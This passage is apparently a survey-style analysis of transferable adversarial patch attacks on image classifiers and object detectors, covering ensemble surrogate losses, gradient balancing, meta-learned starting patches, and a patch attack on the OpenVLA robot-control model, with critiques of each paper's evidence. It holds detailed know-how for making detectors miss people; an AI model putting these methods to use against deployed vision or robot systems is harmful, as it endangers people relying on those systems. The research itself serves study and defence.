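Training on four networks and testing on the fifth is leave-one-out testing. The all-five result uses new pictures but no new networks, so it measures how well one patch works on five known models at once and is weak evidence of transfer to unseen ones. Liu and colleagues' table gives an idea of how much such a result can overstate transfer, where the ensembles averaged 81% on their own surrogates and 32% on the networks left out.

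The full test holds out each network in turn. With five networks, this requires training five patches on four surrogates each, or 20 surrogate passes for every batch of images, compared with five passes for a single patch trained on all of them. The extra computation gives a fair estimate of transfer but doesn't strengthen any patch. Brown and colleagues don't name the held-out network, calling it only "a fifth model". This matters because their pool contained both VGG16 and VGG19, which have the same design but 16 and 19 layers. If the fifth model was one of these, the patch had been trained on the other.

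Even the full version only tests transfer within the pool. All five networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and a company's private model may not have been. Gu and colleagues describe another measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. It is useful for comparing pairs of networks, but it ignores any strength an attack loses on its own surrogates. An attack that fools the surrogate on only ten of 1,000 pictures, and the target on nine of those ten, has a fooling rate of 90%.

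### Ten patches against 127 classifiers

Five networks are a small sample. *ImageNet-Patch*, a benchmark by Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, offers ten finished patches that anyone can test on a classifier without running an optimisation. Each patch aims at one class, such as banana, cup or electric guitar, and measures 50 pixels a side on a picture of 224, about 5% of the area. The objective is a loss ensemble:

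$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{A}\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{J} L(x_j \oplus \mathbf{A}\delta,\, y_t;\, \theta_m)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $x_1$ to $x_J$ are the training pictures, $y_t$ is the target class and $\theta_m$ are the weights of surrogate $m$. $\mathbf{A}$ rotates the patch randomly by up to 22.5° either way and shifts it randomly by up to 68 pixels from the centre, and $\oplus$ pastes the result into the picture. Pintor and colleagues left out Brown's random rescaling of the patch.

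The surrogates were AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, all small by current standards. Each of the 5,000 training rounds put 20 pictures through all three models, so one patch took 15,000 batch passes. Twenty pictures is very few compared with the 614 that most person-detection patches train on, and the learning-theory bound that Huang and colleagues borrowed would predict some overfitting to those 20.

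Pintor and colleagues compared 15 networks in detail, in five groups of three. The table shows the average of their figures for each group. The augmentation group contains networks trained to handle altered images.

| Group | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target class ranked first | Target class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 61.3 | 16.5 | 43.2 | 70.3 |
| Held-out, standard training | 71.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 | 24.2 |
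| Held-out, adversarial training | 60.0 | 45.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Held-out, augmentation | 67.3 | 43.9 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| Held-out, much more training data | 79.5 | 66.9 | 4.7 | 21.6 |

On the standard held-out networks, the patches lowered accuracy by about 24 points but produced the target class on only 7% of pictures. Most of the errors were labels other than the target, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On a further 17% of pictures, the patches moved the target class into the top five but not to first place.

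The adversarially trained networks lost about 15 points of accuracy and almost never output the target class. Pintor and colleagues take this as evidence that patches can still cause untargeted errors in such networks, but some of the loss must come from simply covering part of the picture. As a control, they ran random patches on all 127 networks in their larger test, and accuracy with a patch followed accuracy without one almost along a straight line. With the optimised patches, the networks scattered further from the line, and the adversarially trained ones kept more accuracy than the line predicts. These results appear only in plots, so readers cannot subtract the control from the figures in the table.

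Attack success can vary as much within a group of classifiers as between groups. Among the standard networks, it was 10.6% on Inception-v3 and 1.7% on MobileNet. Such a benchmark is good for spotting a weak classifier quickly, but a classifier that passes it may just be unlike AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Pintor and colleagues call the evaluation approximate and consider an attack computed on the target model a more accurate test.

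In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested the same ten patches on ten classifiers and got similar numbers for convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters. The success rate was 26% to 58% on the three surrogates and 4% to 12% on five held-out convolutional networks. It would be fairer to say that the patches transfer weakly for the targeted error they were made to cause. Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the patches transfer well because accuracy clearly fell on these networks.

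### Ensembles of near relatives

Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) achieved a much higher rate of targeted transfer in *TPatch*, with a patch that stays harmless until sound waves disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture in a particular way. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier output the target class with the blur and the correct class without it, which is stricter than the usual definition. For transfer, they built one ensemble from VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 and another from ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152.

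| Ensemble | Own surrogates (average) | Other family | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | All five held-out networks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three VGGs | 95.4 | 32.0 to 49.4 | 34.3 | 32.8 | 38 |
| Three ResNets | 91.4 | 26.1 to 51.9 | 52.4 | 45.6 | 46 |

The two averages on the right cover different networks, because each ensemble's targets include the other family. The ensembles share only two targets, Inception-v3 and MobileNet-v2. On those, the ResNet ensemble averages 49% and the VGG ensemble about 34%, a wider gap than between their overall averages of 46% and 38%.

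The ensembles can't be confidently credited with the difference from *ImageNet-Patch*, where held-out success was around 7% with a patch of nearly the same size (Zhu and colleagues' main tests used 48 pixels a side). Zhu and colleagues did not test how a patch trained on a single classifier transfers to the others, so there is no baseline for measuring what the second and third related classifiers added. The target classes also differ, and the choice of class can greatly affect success. In Zhu and colleagues' white-box tests on Inception-v3, success was above 99% for "traffic light" and 0.04% for "trolleybus", and classes that were hard on one network tended to be hard on the others. They kept the target class fixed in the transfer tests, and a favourable choice could explain much of the gap.

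A simple example suggests that adding surrogates from the same family helps transfer less than adding surrogates from different families. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of three parts, equally long and at right angles to each other: one common to all classifiers, one common to the family, and one specific to the network. Only the first part helps on an unrelated target. For one surrogate, the cosine between the whole gradient and that part is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. Averaging three networks from the same family shrinks only the network-specific parts, which raises the cosine to 0.65. Averaging three networks from different families also shrinks the family parts, which raises it to 0.77 with the same number of surrogate passes. Real gradients have far less in common than this, as the near-right angles measured by Liu and colleagues show, so only the ordering of these values is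 meaningful.

Including surrogates from the target model's family seems to help an attack transfer, though not always. In Liu and colleagues' leave-one-out test, a held-out ResNet always had two other ResNets among the surrogates, and it assigned the target label to 38% to 46% of pictures. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no relatives among the surrogates, did so for 24% and 11%. The *ImageNet-Patch* surrogates include ResNet-18, yet in Kumar and Agarwal's test the patches did worse on ResNet-50 (7.0%) than on VGG-16 (11.7%). ResNet-50 was also the more accurate of the two without a patch, and a better training recipe may have outweighed the family likeness.

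*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar result for robots, using patches trained on one surrogate at a time. The target was OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera pictures and written instructions. Without an attack, OpenVLA completed about 69% of simulated tasks. Patches trained on Prismatic-7B, the model from which OpenVLA was developed, cut this to between 33% and 41%, depending on the training objective. Patches trained on LLaVA-1.5, which shares some of OpenVLA's components, cut it to about 44%. Patches trained on PaliGemma, which has a different language model and vision component, did little more than a random patch.

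### Vision transformers

All the classifier ensembles above consist of convolutional networks. In Kumar and Agarwal's test, the *ImageNet-Patch* patches almost entirely failed on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, producing the target class on about 0.7% of pictures. Accuracy fell by only about two points, and covering 5% of the picture might cause that drop by itself.

Adding random noise to the patched pictures raised the patches' success rate to 4–6% on ViT-B/16, 9–11% on Swin-Tiny and nearly 30% on ResNet-50. Noise alone should not push a classifier towards one chosen class, so it does seem to strengthen the patches. Kumar and Agarwal's accuracy figures are less useful here because their tables have no column for noise without a patch. Since real cameras produce noise, tests on clean pictures may understate transfer somewhat.

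The transformers resist these patches but are not immune to patch attacks. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a patch method for convolutional detectors to four versions of ViT-B/16, which they had fine-tuned to decide whether a picture shows a person. The patches made the models miss the person in 40% to 99.97% of pictures. Cools and colleagues describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they list a separate number of training steps for each target model, which suggests that they trained a patch on each one. If so, the method carried over to transformers, but these results don't test whether the patches do. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the picture, six to twelve times the share in *ImageNet-Patch*, and there was no control patch. The paper's only example of a patch transferring between models is one photograph,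 in which a patch made for one version of ViT-B/16 lowered another version's confidence that a person was present from 99% to 30%.

Attacks that alter the whole picture suggest that a better ensemble might include transformers as well as convolutional networks. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), success on transformers dropped notably when all the surrogates were convolutional. With the number of surrogates fixed and at least one of each kind among them, a larger share of transformers raised success on held-out transformers and made little difference on convolutional networks. An attacker could therefore replace some convolutional surrogates with transformers without running more passes, although the compute per pass would depend on the size of the networks. Neither Kumar and Agarwal nor Cools and colleagues trained a universal patch on such a mixture,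 so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to patches.

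## First ensembles of object detectors, 2019 to 2020

A patch trained on classifiers does little to a detector beyond covering part of the picture. *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, reports that Brown and colleagues' toaster patch failed to fool Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues later tested the toaster patch on two versions of Faster R-CNN, whose AP for people was 78.7 and 82.2 without a patch. It lowered these scores to 51.9 and 54.0, but a plain grey patch lowered them more, to 45.9 and 50.0. An attacker therefore has to train on detectors, and training on several at once requires a loss that suits all of them.

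### Why one loss is hard to find

Detectors differ in how many candidate boxes they score. According to *DPatch*, YOLOv2 scores 2,000 for a 640×640-pixel image, while Faster R-CNN produces about 20,000 regions.

Detectors also differ in how they score confidence. YOLOv2 gives each candidate box an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any kind, and a separate probability for each class. In Faster R-CNN, the region proposal network produces the objectness score and the second-stage network produces the class probabilities.

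Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) suggested two reasons in *DPAttack* why the two-stage design is harder to attack. Faster R-CNN uses a feature map that shrinks the image by a factor of 4, compared with 32 for YOLOv4, so each feature depends on a smaller part of the image and a small patch affects fewer features. The second stage also pools all the features inside a proposal, including those the patch did not affect.

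### AdvPatch

Thys and colleagues avoided the problem of combining detectors by training on YOLOv2 alone. Their method, AdvPatch, minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The non-printability score $L_{nps}$ sums the distance from each patch pixel to the nearest printable colour. The total variation $L_{tv}$ sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is lower for smooth patterns than for noisy ones. $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score in the picture. Thys and colleagues set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by trial.

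Thys and colleagues kept the patch at the centre of each person's box during training. They rotated it by up to 20° either way, randomly changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. In most of the failures in their test pictures, the patch was off centre on the person.

They also tried two other versions of the detection term, one using the probability of the class "person" and the other using the product of that probability and objectness. The table gives YOLOv2's recall on the INRIA test images, with the detector's own boxes on the unpatched images as ground truth.

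| Patch | People still detected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Trained to lower the class probability | 77.58 |
| Trained to lower the product | 39.31 |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46 |

Lowering the class probability tended to make the detector classify the person as something else. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to transfer poorly to detectors whose training data had no teddy bears. Lowering objectness doesn't depend on a particular class, so it is the better choice for transfer, and it was also the strongest attack on YOLOv2. Later papers, including *T-SEA*, use the objectness version as their baseline.

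### A loss for several detectors

Wu and colleagues reduced every detector to a list of scores, one per candidate box. For two-stage detectors they used the objectness scores of the region proposal network, and for one-stage detectors the score of the "person" class. A positive score means that the detector thinks the box contains something. Their ensemble loss is

$$L_{ens}(P) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\big(\max\{0,\ 1 + s_{ij}\}\big)^2\Big]$$

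Here $s_{ij}$ is the score that detector $j$ gives to candidate $i$ when each person in the image carries a randomly transformed copy of the patch $P$, and the average runs over images and transformations. A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.25, and one with a score of −3 adds nothing. The optimization therefore ignores boxes the detector has already rejected by a wide margin. It pushes down the scores of all the remaining candidates at once, whereas AdvPatch pushes down only the highest score at each step.

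Wu and colleagues also added a small smoothness penalty. A patch trained on one version of Faster R-CNN lowered that detector's AP to 24.5 with the penalty and 26.9 without it. Rendering shrinks the patch, so some of its pixels rarely affect the image, and the penalty keeps those pixels similar to their neighbours.

They trained for 400 epochs on 10,000 COCO images of people, about 16 times as many images as in the INRIA training set, so each surrogate processed four million images. With a batch size of eight, that would take 500,000 surrogate passes for one detector and 1.5 million for three.

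The surrogates were YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN built on ResNet-50. One version, R50-C4, proposes regions from features at a single resolution, and the other, R50-FPN, uses features at several. Wu and colleagues also retrained all four detectors from scratch to test whether a patch still works on a detector with the same design but different weights.

### Transfer between object classes

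Wu and colleagues took patches trained to hide people, horses or buses and tested them on all 20 classes of the Pascal VOC dataset. The table shows results for four of these classes and the average over all 20, calculated from their figures.

| Patch | Person | Horse | Bus | TV | Average of 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Grey | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 | 61.8 | 18.0 |
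| Person | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 5.3 |
| Horse | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| Bus | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 29.5 | 14.5 |

The person patch lowered AP more than the grey patch did for every class, and it hid horses and buses better than the patches trained for them. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because people appear in pictures with most other kinds of object.

The grey patch is a control meant to rule out covering as the cause of the drop, but it accounts for most of it. Grey lowers the average by 57 points, the person patch by 70, and the horse and bus patches by only two or three more than grey. On horses, the horse patch is even less effective than grey. The person patch does transfer between classes, but it is rather doubtful that the other two do.

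### Transfer between detectors

The results across detectors are stronger. The table shows AP for people on COCO, and a dagger marks a detector the patch was trained on. The last column averages over the four detectors shown and their retrained copies.

| Patch trained on | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 75.5 |
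| Grey control | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 51.8 |
| R50-C4 | 24.5† | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 | 37.3 |
| R50-FPN | 20.9 | 23.5† | 22.6 | 40.2 | 25.1 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7† | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8† | 25.7 |
| YOLOv2, then R50-FPN | 25.6 | 24.2† | 18.9† | 31.6 | 24.2 |
| YOLOv2 + R50-FPN | 20.0 | 23.2† | 17.5† | 39.0 | 23.7 |
| YOLOv2 + YOLOv3 + retrained R50-FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4† | 29.8† | 21.2 |

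Wu and colleagues concluded that the ensemble patches were better than those trained on Faster R-CNN but worse than those trained on YOLO. Their results support this for YOLOv2 but not for YOLOv3, because the YOLOv3 patch was weaker on average than every ensemble patch. A patch trained on YOLOv2 alone beat the three-detector ensemble patch with a third of the computation.

The ensemble patches were clearly weaker than the YOLOv2 patch only on YOLO detectors. Averaged over R50-C4, R50-FPN and their retrained copies, AP was 20.8 under the YOLOv2 patch, 20.7 under the two-detector ensemble and 21.0 under the three-detector ensemble (lower AP means a stronger attack). Averaged over the two YOLO designs and their copies, AP was 15.5, 26.7 and 21.5, in the same order. The three-detector ensemble left YOLOv3 with an AP of 29.8 despite training on it, while the YOLOv2 patch, which was not trained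 on YOLOv3, left it with 18.1.

The YOLOv2 patch lowered the AP of two Faster R-CNN detectors, R50-C4 and R50-FPN, more than the patches trained on those detectors did. Training on Faster R-CNN therefore did not find the strongest available patch. One possible reason is that the loss attacks only the proposal stage. Another is picture size, since Wu and colleagues trained on pictures with a short side of 250 pixels and tested at 800. They had found that the lower resolution gave stronger patches, but it may still have limited these patches.

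Thys and colleagues had reported poor transfer from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN. A plausible reason this YOLOv2 patch did better is its larger and more varied set of training pictures. Wu and colleagues also trained a YOLOv2 patch on INRIA and photographed a printed poster of it. The poster worked well against YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors than their COCO patch did.

Wu and colleagues also tested the patches on six detectors not used as surrogates, and all the patches substantially lowered AP. But the six detectors had much in common. Four were R-CNN detectors with feature pyramids like that of R50-FPN, and the other two, RetinaNet and FCOS, used the same ResNet-50 network. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers, so readers cannot subtract the effect of the grey control.

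Patches trained on ensembles gave the strongest attacks on pictures from VOC and INRIA. The test detectors were R50-FPN and R50-C4, and every ensemble included R50-FPN or its retrained copy. The results are good evidence that the patches work on new pictures, but they don't show that ensembles improve transfer to new detector designs.

Wu and colleagues also used the posters for a small test of data augmentation. They trained one YOLOv2 patch with resizing as the only random transformation. In photographs, it lowered AP less than the ordinary patch did, though the gap was smaller when they counted successes instead. A patch trained with simulated fabric crumpling also did worse than the ordinary one, probably because the added distortion made training harder.

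### How averaging favours one detector

Adding losses can produce an ensemble like the following, in which all the numbers are invented. Detectors A and B have gradients at right angles, so a small step along one does nothing against the other detector. A's gradient is nine times as long as B's. Against a held-out detector C, a step along A's gradient has 0.3 of the effect of the best possible step, and a step along B's gradient has 0.6. The table shows the effect of one small step of fixed size against each detector, as a share of the effect of the best possible step.

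| Step computed from | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| B alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Sum of both gradients | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Both gradients scaled to equal length | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The summed gradient is $(9, 1)$, which points almost entirely in A's direction. Averaging halves its length but does not change its direction. On C, the ensemble does slightly better than A alone and much worse than B alone. Wu and colleagues found the same order with Faster R-CNN as A and YOLOv2 as B. Scaling the gradients to equal length before adding them gives the best result on C, with the same number of surrogate passes. The optimiser Adam, which both Thys and Wu used, does not stop A's gradient from dominating, because it rescales each pixel's gradient only after the detectors' gradients have been added.

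The figures in Wu and colleagues' paper fit this explanation, although Wu and colleagues did not offer it. Training a patch on both YOLOv2 and R50-FPN, instead of R50-FPN alone, changed its score by at most 1.6 points on seven of the eight detectors. On the eighth, YOLOv2 itself, the ensemble patch was 5.1 points stronger.

Their loss would also tend to favour R50-FPN, because it sums over every candidate box and R50-FPN scores boxes at several resolutions. However, only boxes scoring above −1 count, and Wu and colleagues did not report the sizes of the separate losses. Some of the same pattern could also arise if the detectors conflict and the patch has too few pixels to satisfy both.

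*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) later measured the imbalance directly. It found that losses differ widely between detectors and that those with large losses dominate the optimisation, which lowers success on the rest. Its attacks altered whole images. For patches, the evidence in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) is more visual. A patch trained on the summed losses of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 looked like one trained on YOLOv5 alone, which suggested that it relied almost entirely on YOLOv5, the easier of the two to attack. However, the figure's caption calls the patch a fusion of both, so the resemblance is a matter of judgement.

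A surrogate detector's loss can be large because its scores run on a larger scale, which calls for lowering its weight, or because the patch has not yet fooled it, which calls for raising its weight. Tan and colleagues used min-max weighting, which gives more weight to the surrogate that the patch currently fools least. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead lowers the weight of surrogates with large losses.

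### Two-detector attacks in the 2020 contest

A contest run by Alibaba and Tsinghua University in 2020 led several groups to attack YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN at the same time. Contestants made a new set of patches for each of 1,000 COCO pictures, so none of these patches is universal. The score rewarded contestants for removing bounding boxes and for changing few pixels.

Zhao, Yan and Wei (2020), in *Object Hider*, ran into the imbalance when choosing where to put the patches. They attacked each detector separately and found that the resulting noise differed in magnitude and was hard to balance. They therefore picked out the strongest areas for each detector, normalised them and combined them by a vote across the detectors, adding a third, EfficientDet. This scored 3,071 out of a possible 4,000 or so, against 2,713 for choosing areas by a heatmap of the detectors' gradients. They balanced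 only the choice of location, and used a plain sum of the original two detectors' confidences to compute the pixels. The contest included two black-box models, but Zhao and colleagues published scores only for YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN.

In DPAttack, "ensemble" means trying six patch shapes and keeping the best for each picture. The method has no balancing step. It removed every box in 98.3% of pictures on YOLOv4 and 76.5% on Faster R-CNN. Wu, Dai and Xia did not test it on a held-out detector.

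The attack that did balance gradients came a year later, from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RPATTACK*. At each step it changes the picture $x^*_k$ by

$$x^*_{k+1} = x^*_k + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J_i)$$

where $J_i$ is the loss for detector $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. Taking the sign of each detector's gradient before adding discards its length, so a detector with gradients nine times as large moves the pixels no further than the other. The weight $w_i$ is at least 1 and rises with the difference between the numbers of boxes detected in the attacked and original pictures.

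The full attack made both detectors miss every object in the VOC test pictures while changing 0.32% of the pixels, but the balancing contributed little. In a test on pictures of sheep, balancing raised the share of boxes removed from 94.3% to 95.2% on YOLOv4 and from 89.2% to 89.6% on Faster R-CNN. Both detectors were surrogates, and Huang, Wang and colleagues did not measure whether balancing helped against a detector the attack had not trained on.

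## Meta-learned starting patches, from 2021

The ensemble methods above change the losses that the optimiser averages but not the pixels it starts from, which can also affect the final patch. From 2021, several groups used ideas from meta-learning, either to learn a good starting pattern or to use some surrogates as stand-ins for the unknown target during training.

Meta-learning uses many related tasks to find a starting point from which a model can learn a new task in a few training steps. A network trained this way on forty alphabets, for example, may need only a handful of examples to learn the letters of another. In patch training, the pixels take the place of the network's weights, and a task can be a new model, a new target class or a new set of pictures. An inner loop copies the current starting patch and adapts each copy to one task for a few steps. An outer loop then adjusts the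 starting patch so that the next round of adaptation works better.

### The Reptile update

The best-known version of meta-learning, from 2017, computes how each inner step would change if the start changed, which requires second derivatives. Reptile, which Nichol, Achiam and Schulman published in 2018, leaves that out and simply moves the start part of the way towards the adapted copies. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) applied it to patches in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*:

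$$\Xi_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,\Xi + s\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i$$

$\Xi$ is the starting patch, $\xi_1$ to $\xi_N$ are the copies after adaptation, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the start moves toward the mean of those copies. For example, a pixel might start at 0.40, with one copy adapted to 0.60 on one task and a separate copy adapted to 0.80 on another. The mean of the adapted values is 0.70, so if $s$ is 0.25, the new start is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.475. The next round adapts two new copies from 0.475.

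The number of inner steps matters a great deal. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for task $i$ and $\alpha$ the inner step size. With a single inner step, each adapted copy is $\Xi + \alpha g_i$, and the Reptile update becomes

$$\Xi_{\text{new}} = \Xi + s\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

With one inner step, Reptile takes an ordinary step along the average gradient. If each task is a surrogate, this is the loss ensemble with a smaller step size. From the second inner step on, the optimiser computes the gradient at a patch that has already moved, so the update also reflects how each task's gradient changes. Any advantage of Reptile over a plain average must come from this effect. The Common Weakness Attack, an ensemble method from 2023, includes a similar step.

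Adaptation also needs a gradient, which an attacker doesn't have for a held-out model. A start that adapts to any new network in five steps therefore helps directly only when the attacker can read that network's weights. To improve transfer, a meta-learned start has to lead the optimiser to a better patch while it trains on the surrogates, which is a weaker and less obvious benefit than learning to attack new models quickly.

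### Keeping up with a model in training

Metzen and colleagues used Reptile for defence, where the gradient is always available. They wanted to make a classifier robust to universal patches by adversarial training, which requires a strong patch at every training step. A universal patch takes thousands of steps to compute, and each update to the classifier's weights makes it slightly out of date. Some earlier defences computed a set of patches in advance, but a classifier easily overfits to a fixed set. Another earlier defence, universal adversarial training, kept one patch and updated it by a single gradient step per batch. In Reptile's terms, that is one stored patch, one inner step and $s = 1$.

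Metzen and colleagues stored 1,000 patches and repeated four operations during training:

1. For each training picture, draw five stored patches at random and keep the one that gives the highest loss.
2. Copy that patch and improve the copy for five steps on that picture.
3. Update the classifier's weights on the picture with the improved copy pasted in.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved copy ($s = 0.25$).

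Each of the 1,000 stored patches also had its own fixed target class and step size, so that they would not all exploit the same weakness. There were five patches for each of the 200 classes, and each patch started as a scaled-down training image of its target class.

The test used 64×64-pixel images from Tiny ImageNet and 24×24-pixel patches, which covered about 14% of each image. Metzen and colleagues attacked each trained classifier for 2,500 steps. Some attacks started from random noise, photographs or patches that had worked earlier in training, and others used only smooth patterns. The table gives accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, averaged over five training runs.

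| Training method | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.02 |
| Universal adversarial training | 0.09 |
| Meta adversarial training, complete | 0.53 |
| … with one inner step | 0.45 |
| … with $s = 1$ | 0.50 |
| … without target classes | 0.50 |
| … without choosing the worst of five patches | 0.48 |
| … with stored patches that start as random noise | 0.23 |

The complete method's accuracy was 0.59 on clean pictures and only 6 points lower, 0.53, under attack. That is a large improvement on 0.09, but meta-learning itself accounts for a fairly small share of it in the ablations. Using a single inner step lowers accuracy by 8 points and setting $s = 1$ lowers it by 3, while replacing the photographs with random noise lowers it by 30. Metzen and colleagues didn't remove the inner steps and the partial move together in this test, so the two could matter more jointly than the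 separate figures suggest. Even so, most of the gain seems to come from keeping many varied patches that start from photographs.

The starting patch mattered a lot for the classifier from universal adversarial training. Its accuracy was 0.41 against patches that the attack optimised from random noise, but only 0.09 against patches optimised from photographs for the same number of steps. The classifier had trained against a patch that itself started as noise, so it was probably prepared for noise starts but not for photographs. On a classifier without any defence, the two starts did equally well. The photographs were not meta-learned, but the result still shows that testing a defended model only with patches from random starts can easily overestimate its robustness.

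Metzen and colleagues also trained a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector. A patch covering 0.45% of the picture lowered the standard detector's mAP from 0.41 to 0.09, partly by making it report lights that weren't there. Under attack, the detector trained with universal adversarial training had an mAP of 0.26, and the meta-learned version had 0.35, or 0.38 when its patches started from photographs. The meta-learned version's mAP was 0.27 with one inner step, and 0.17 with one inner step and one stored patch.

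With five inner steps, each batch needs six forward and backward passes, five for the patch and one for the classifier. Choosing among five stored patches adds five forward passes. Training took about two days on one graphics processor, against 11 hours for standard training. Using meta-learned starting patches added only an hour compared with ordinary adversarial training with the same number of steps. Training would have taken much longer if the defenders had tried to optimize equally strong patches from scratch at every step.

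None of this measures transfer to another architecture. Metzen and colleagues use "transfer attack" to mean reusing patches from earlier epochs of the same model. They also left their 1,000 learned patches out of the final attacks because they thought including them might bias the evaluation, so their results don't show how well those patches would work as starting points for an attack.

### Holding back a surrogate

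To improve transfer, an attacker can instead split the surrogates at each step, treating some as known models and another as the unknown target, and favour patch changes that carry over from the first group to the second. Meta-learning researchers call these groups meta-train and meta-test. Both groups are surrogates, so a real test of transfer still requires held-out models.

Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Attack*, applied this kind of task to physical attacks. Each task combines a small support set of pictures, a query set and a target model. According to a survey by Wei and colleagues, the algorithm trains a generative attack model to work across classes and networks. It therefore learns the weights of a network that produces attacks, rather than the pixels of one patch. Feng and colleagues report better robustness and generalisation than earlier physical attacks on two datasets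 and in four experimental settings. A separate 2019 method, also called Meta-Attack, learns to estimate gradients from queries to the target model.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report the clearest numbers in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*. They attacked individual images, changing each pixel by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, so their results don't cover patches or universal attacks. Each round of the attack draws six models at random from ten ImageNet classifiers that serve as surrogates. The attack changes the image over several steps using the averaged outputs of five of them, then takes one more step using the sixth. It adds only the change from that last step to the image as it stood before the round.

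Suppose a pixel has the value 100. Five inner steps of size 1, four up and one down, take it to 103, and the sixth model's step then raises it by 0.4 to 103.4. The attack discards the five inner steps and adds only the 0.4 to the original value, so the next round starts from 100.4. The inner steps still matter because they produce the picture on which the sixth model's gradient is computed, and that picture already fools the other five models.

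Yuan and colleagues justified the design with a first-order approximation. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ be the loss of the sixth model, and let $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradients of the five and of the sixth. For one inner step of size $\alpha$,

$$J_{\text{test}}(x + \alpha\, g_{\text{train}}) \approx J_{\text{test}}(x) + \alpha\, g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{test}}$$

The second term is large when the two gradients point the same way, so maximising the whole expression favours pictures for which the same next step works on different models. The attack follows only part of this objective's gradient, because it doesn't differentiate through the inner steps. It includes how the sixth model's gradient changes as the picture moves, but leaves out the same changes for the five other models. Since the models swap roles at random, averaging over many rounds should roughly restore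 the missing part.

They also measured the cosine similarity between the finished perturbations and the gradients of three held-out networks. It was between −0.10 and −0.07 for the plain ensemble attack and between 0.07 and 0.11 for their attack. The shift is in the predicted direction, but all six values are close to zero. It is also odd that the plain attack's values are negative, since it fooled those networks on more than 96% of images. The approximation is a reasonable motivation for their method, but these measurements are rather weak evidence for it.

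A round with five surrogates and $K$ inner steps takes $5K + 1$ surrogate passes. With eight inner steps, that is 41 passes a round and 1,640 over 40 rounds. The plain ensemble attack runs the picture through all ten surrogates for 40 steps, or 400 passes. Yuan and colleagues also ran their attack for only ten rounds, or 410 passes, which took nearly the same time per picture as the plain ensemble attack. The table gives the average success of untargeted attacks on six held-out models, calculated from their figures. Each row uses a different basic attack for the schemes to build on.

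| Basic attack | Plain ensemble, 400 passes | Held-back surrogate, 410 passes | Held-back surrogate, 1,640 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 67.2 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| Input diversity | 85.1 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
| Input diversity and blurred gradient | 92.1 | 94.0 | 94.7 |

At equal computation, holding back a surrogate adds about 2 points. The gain is smaller with less computation. With two inner steps and ten rounds, the attack takes 110 passes and reaches 91.1%, against 90.5% for a plain ensemble with 100 passes. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because the darkened copies of Lin and colleagues took almost four times as long as momentum alone in the same test and did worse on the held-out models (63.3%).

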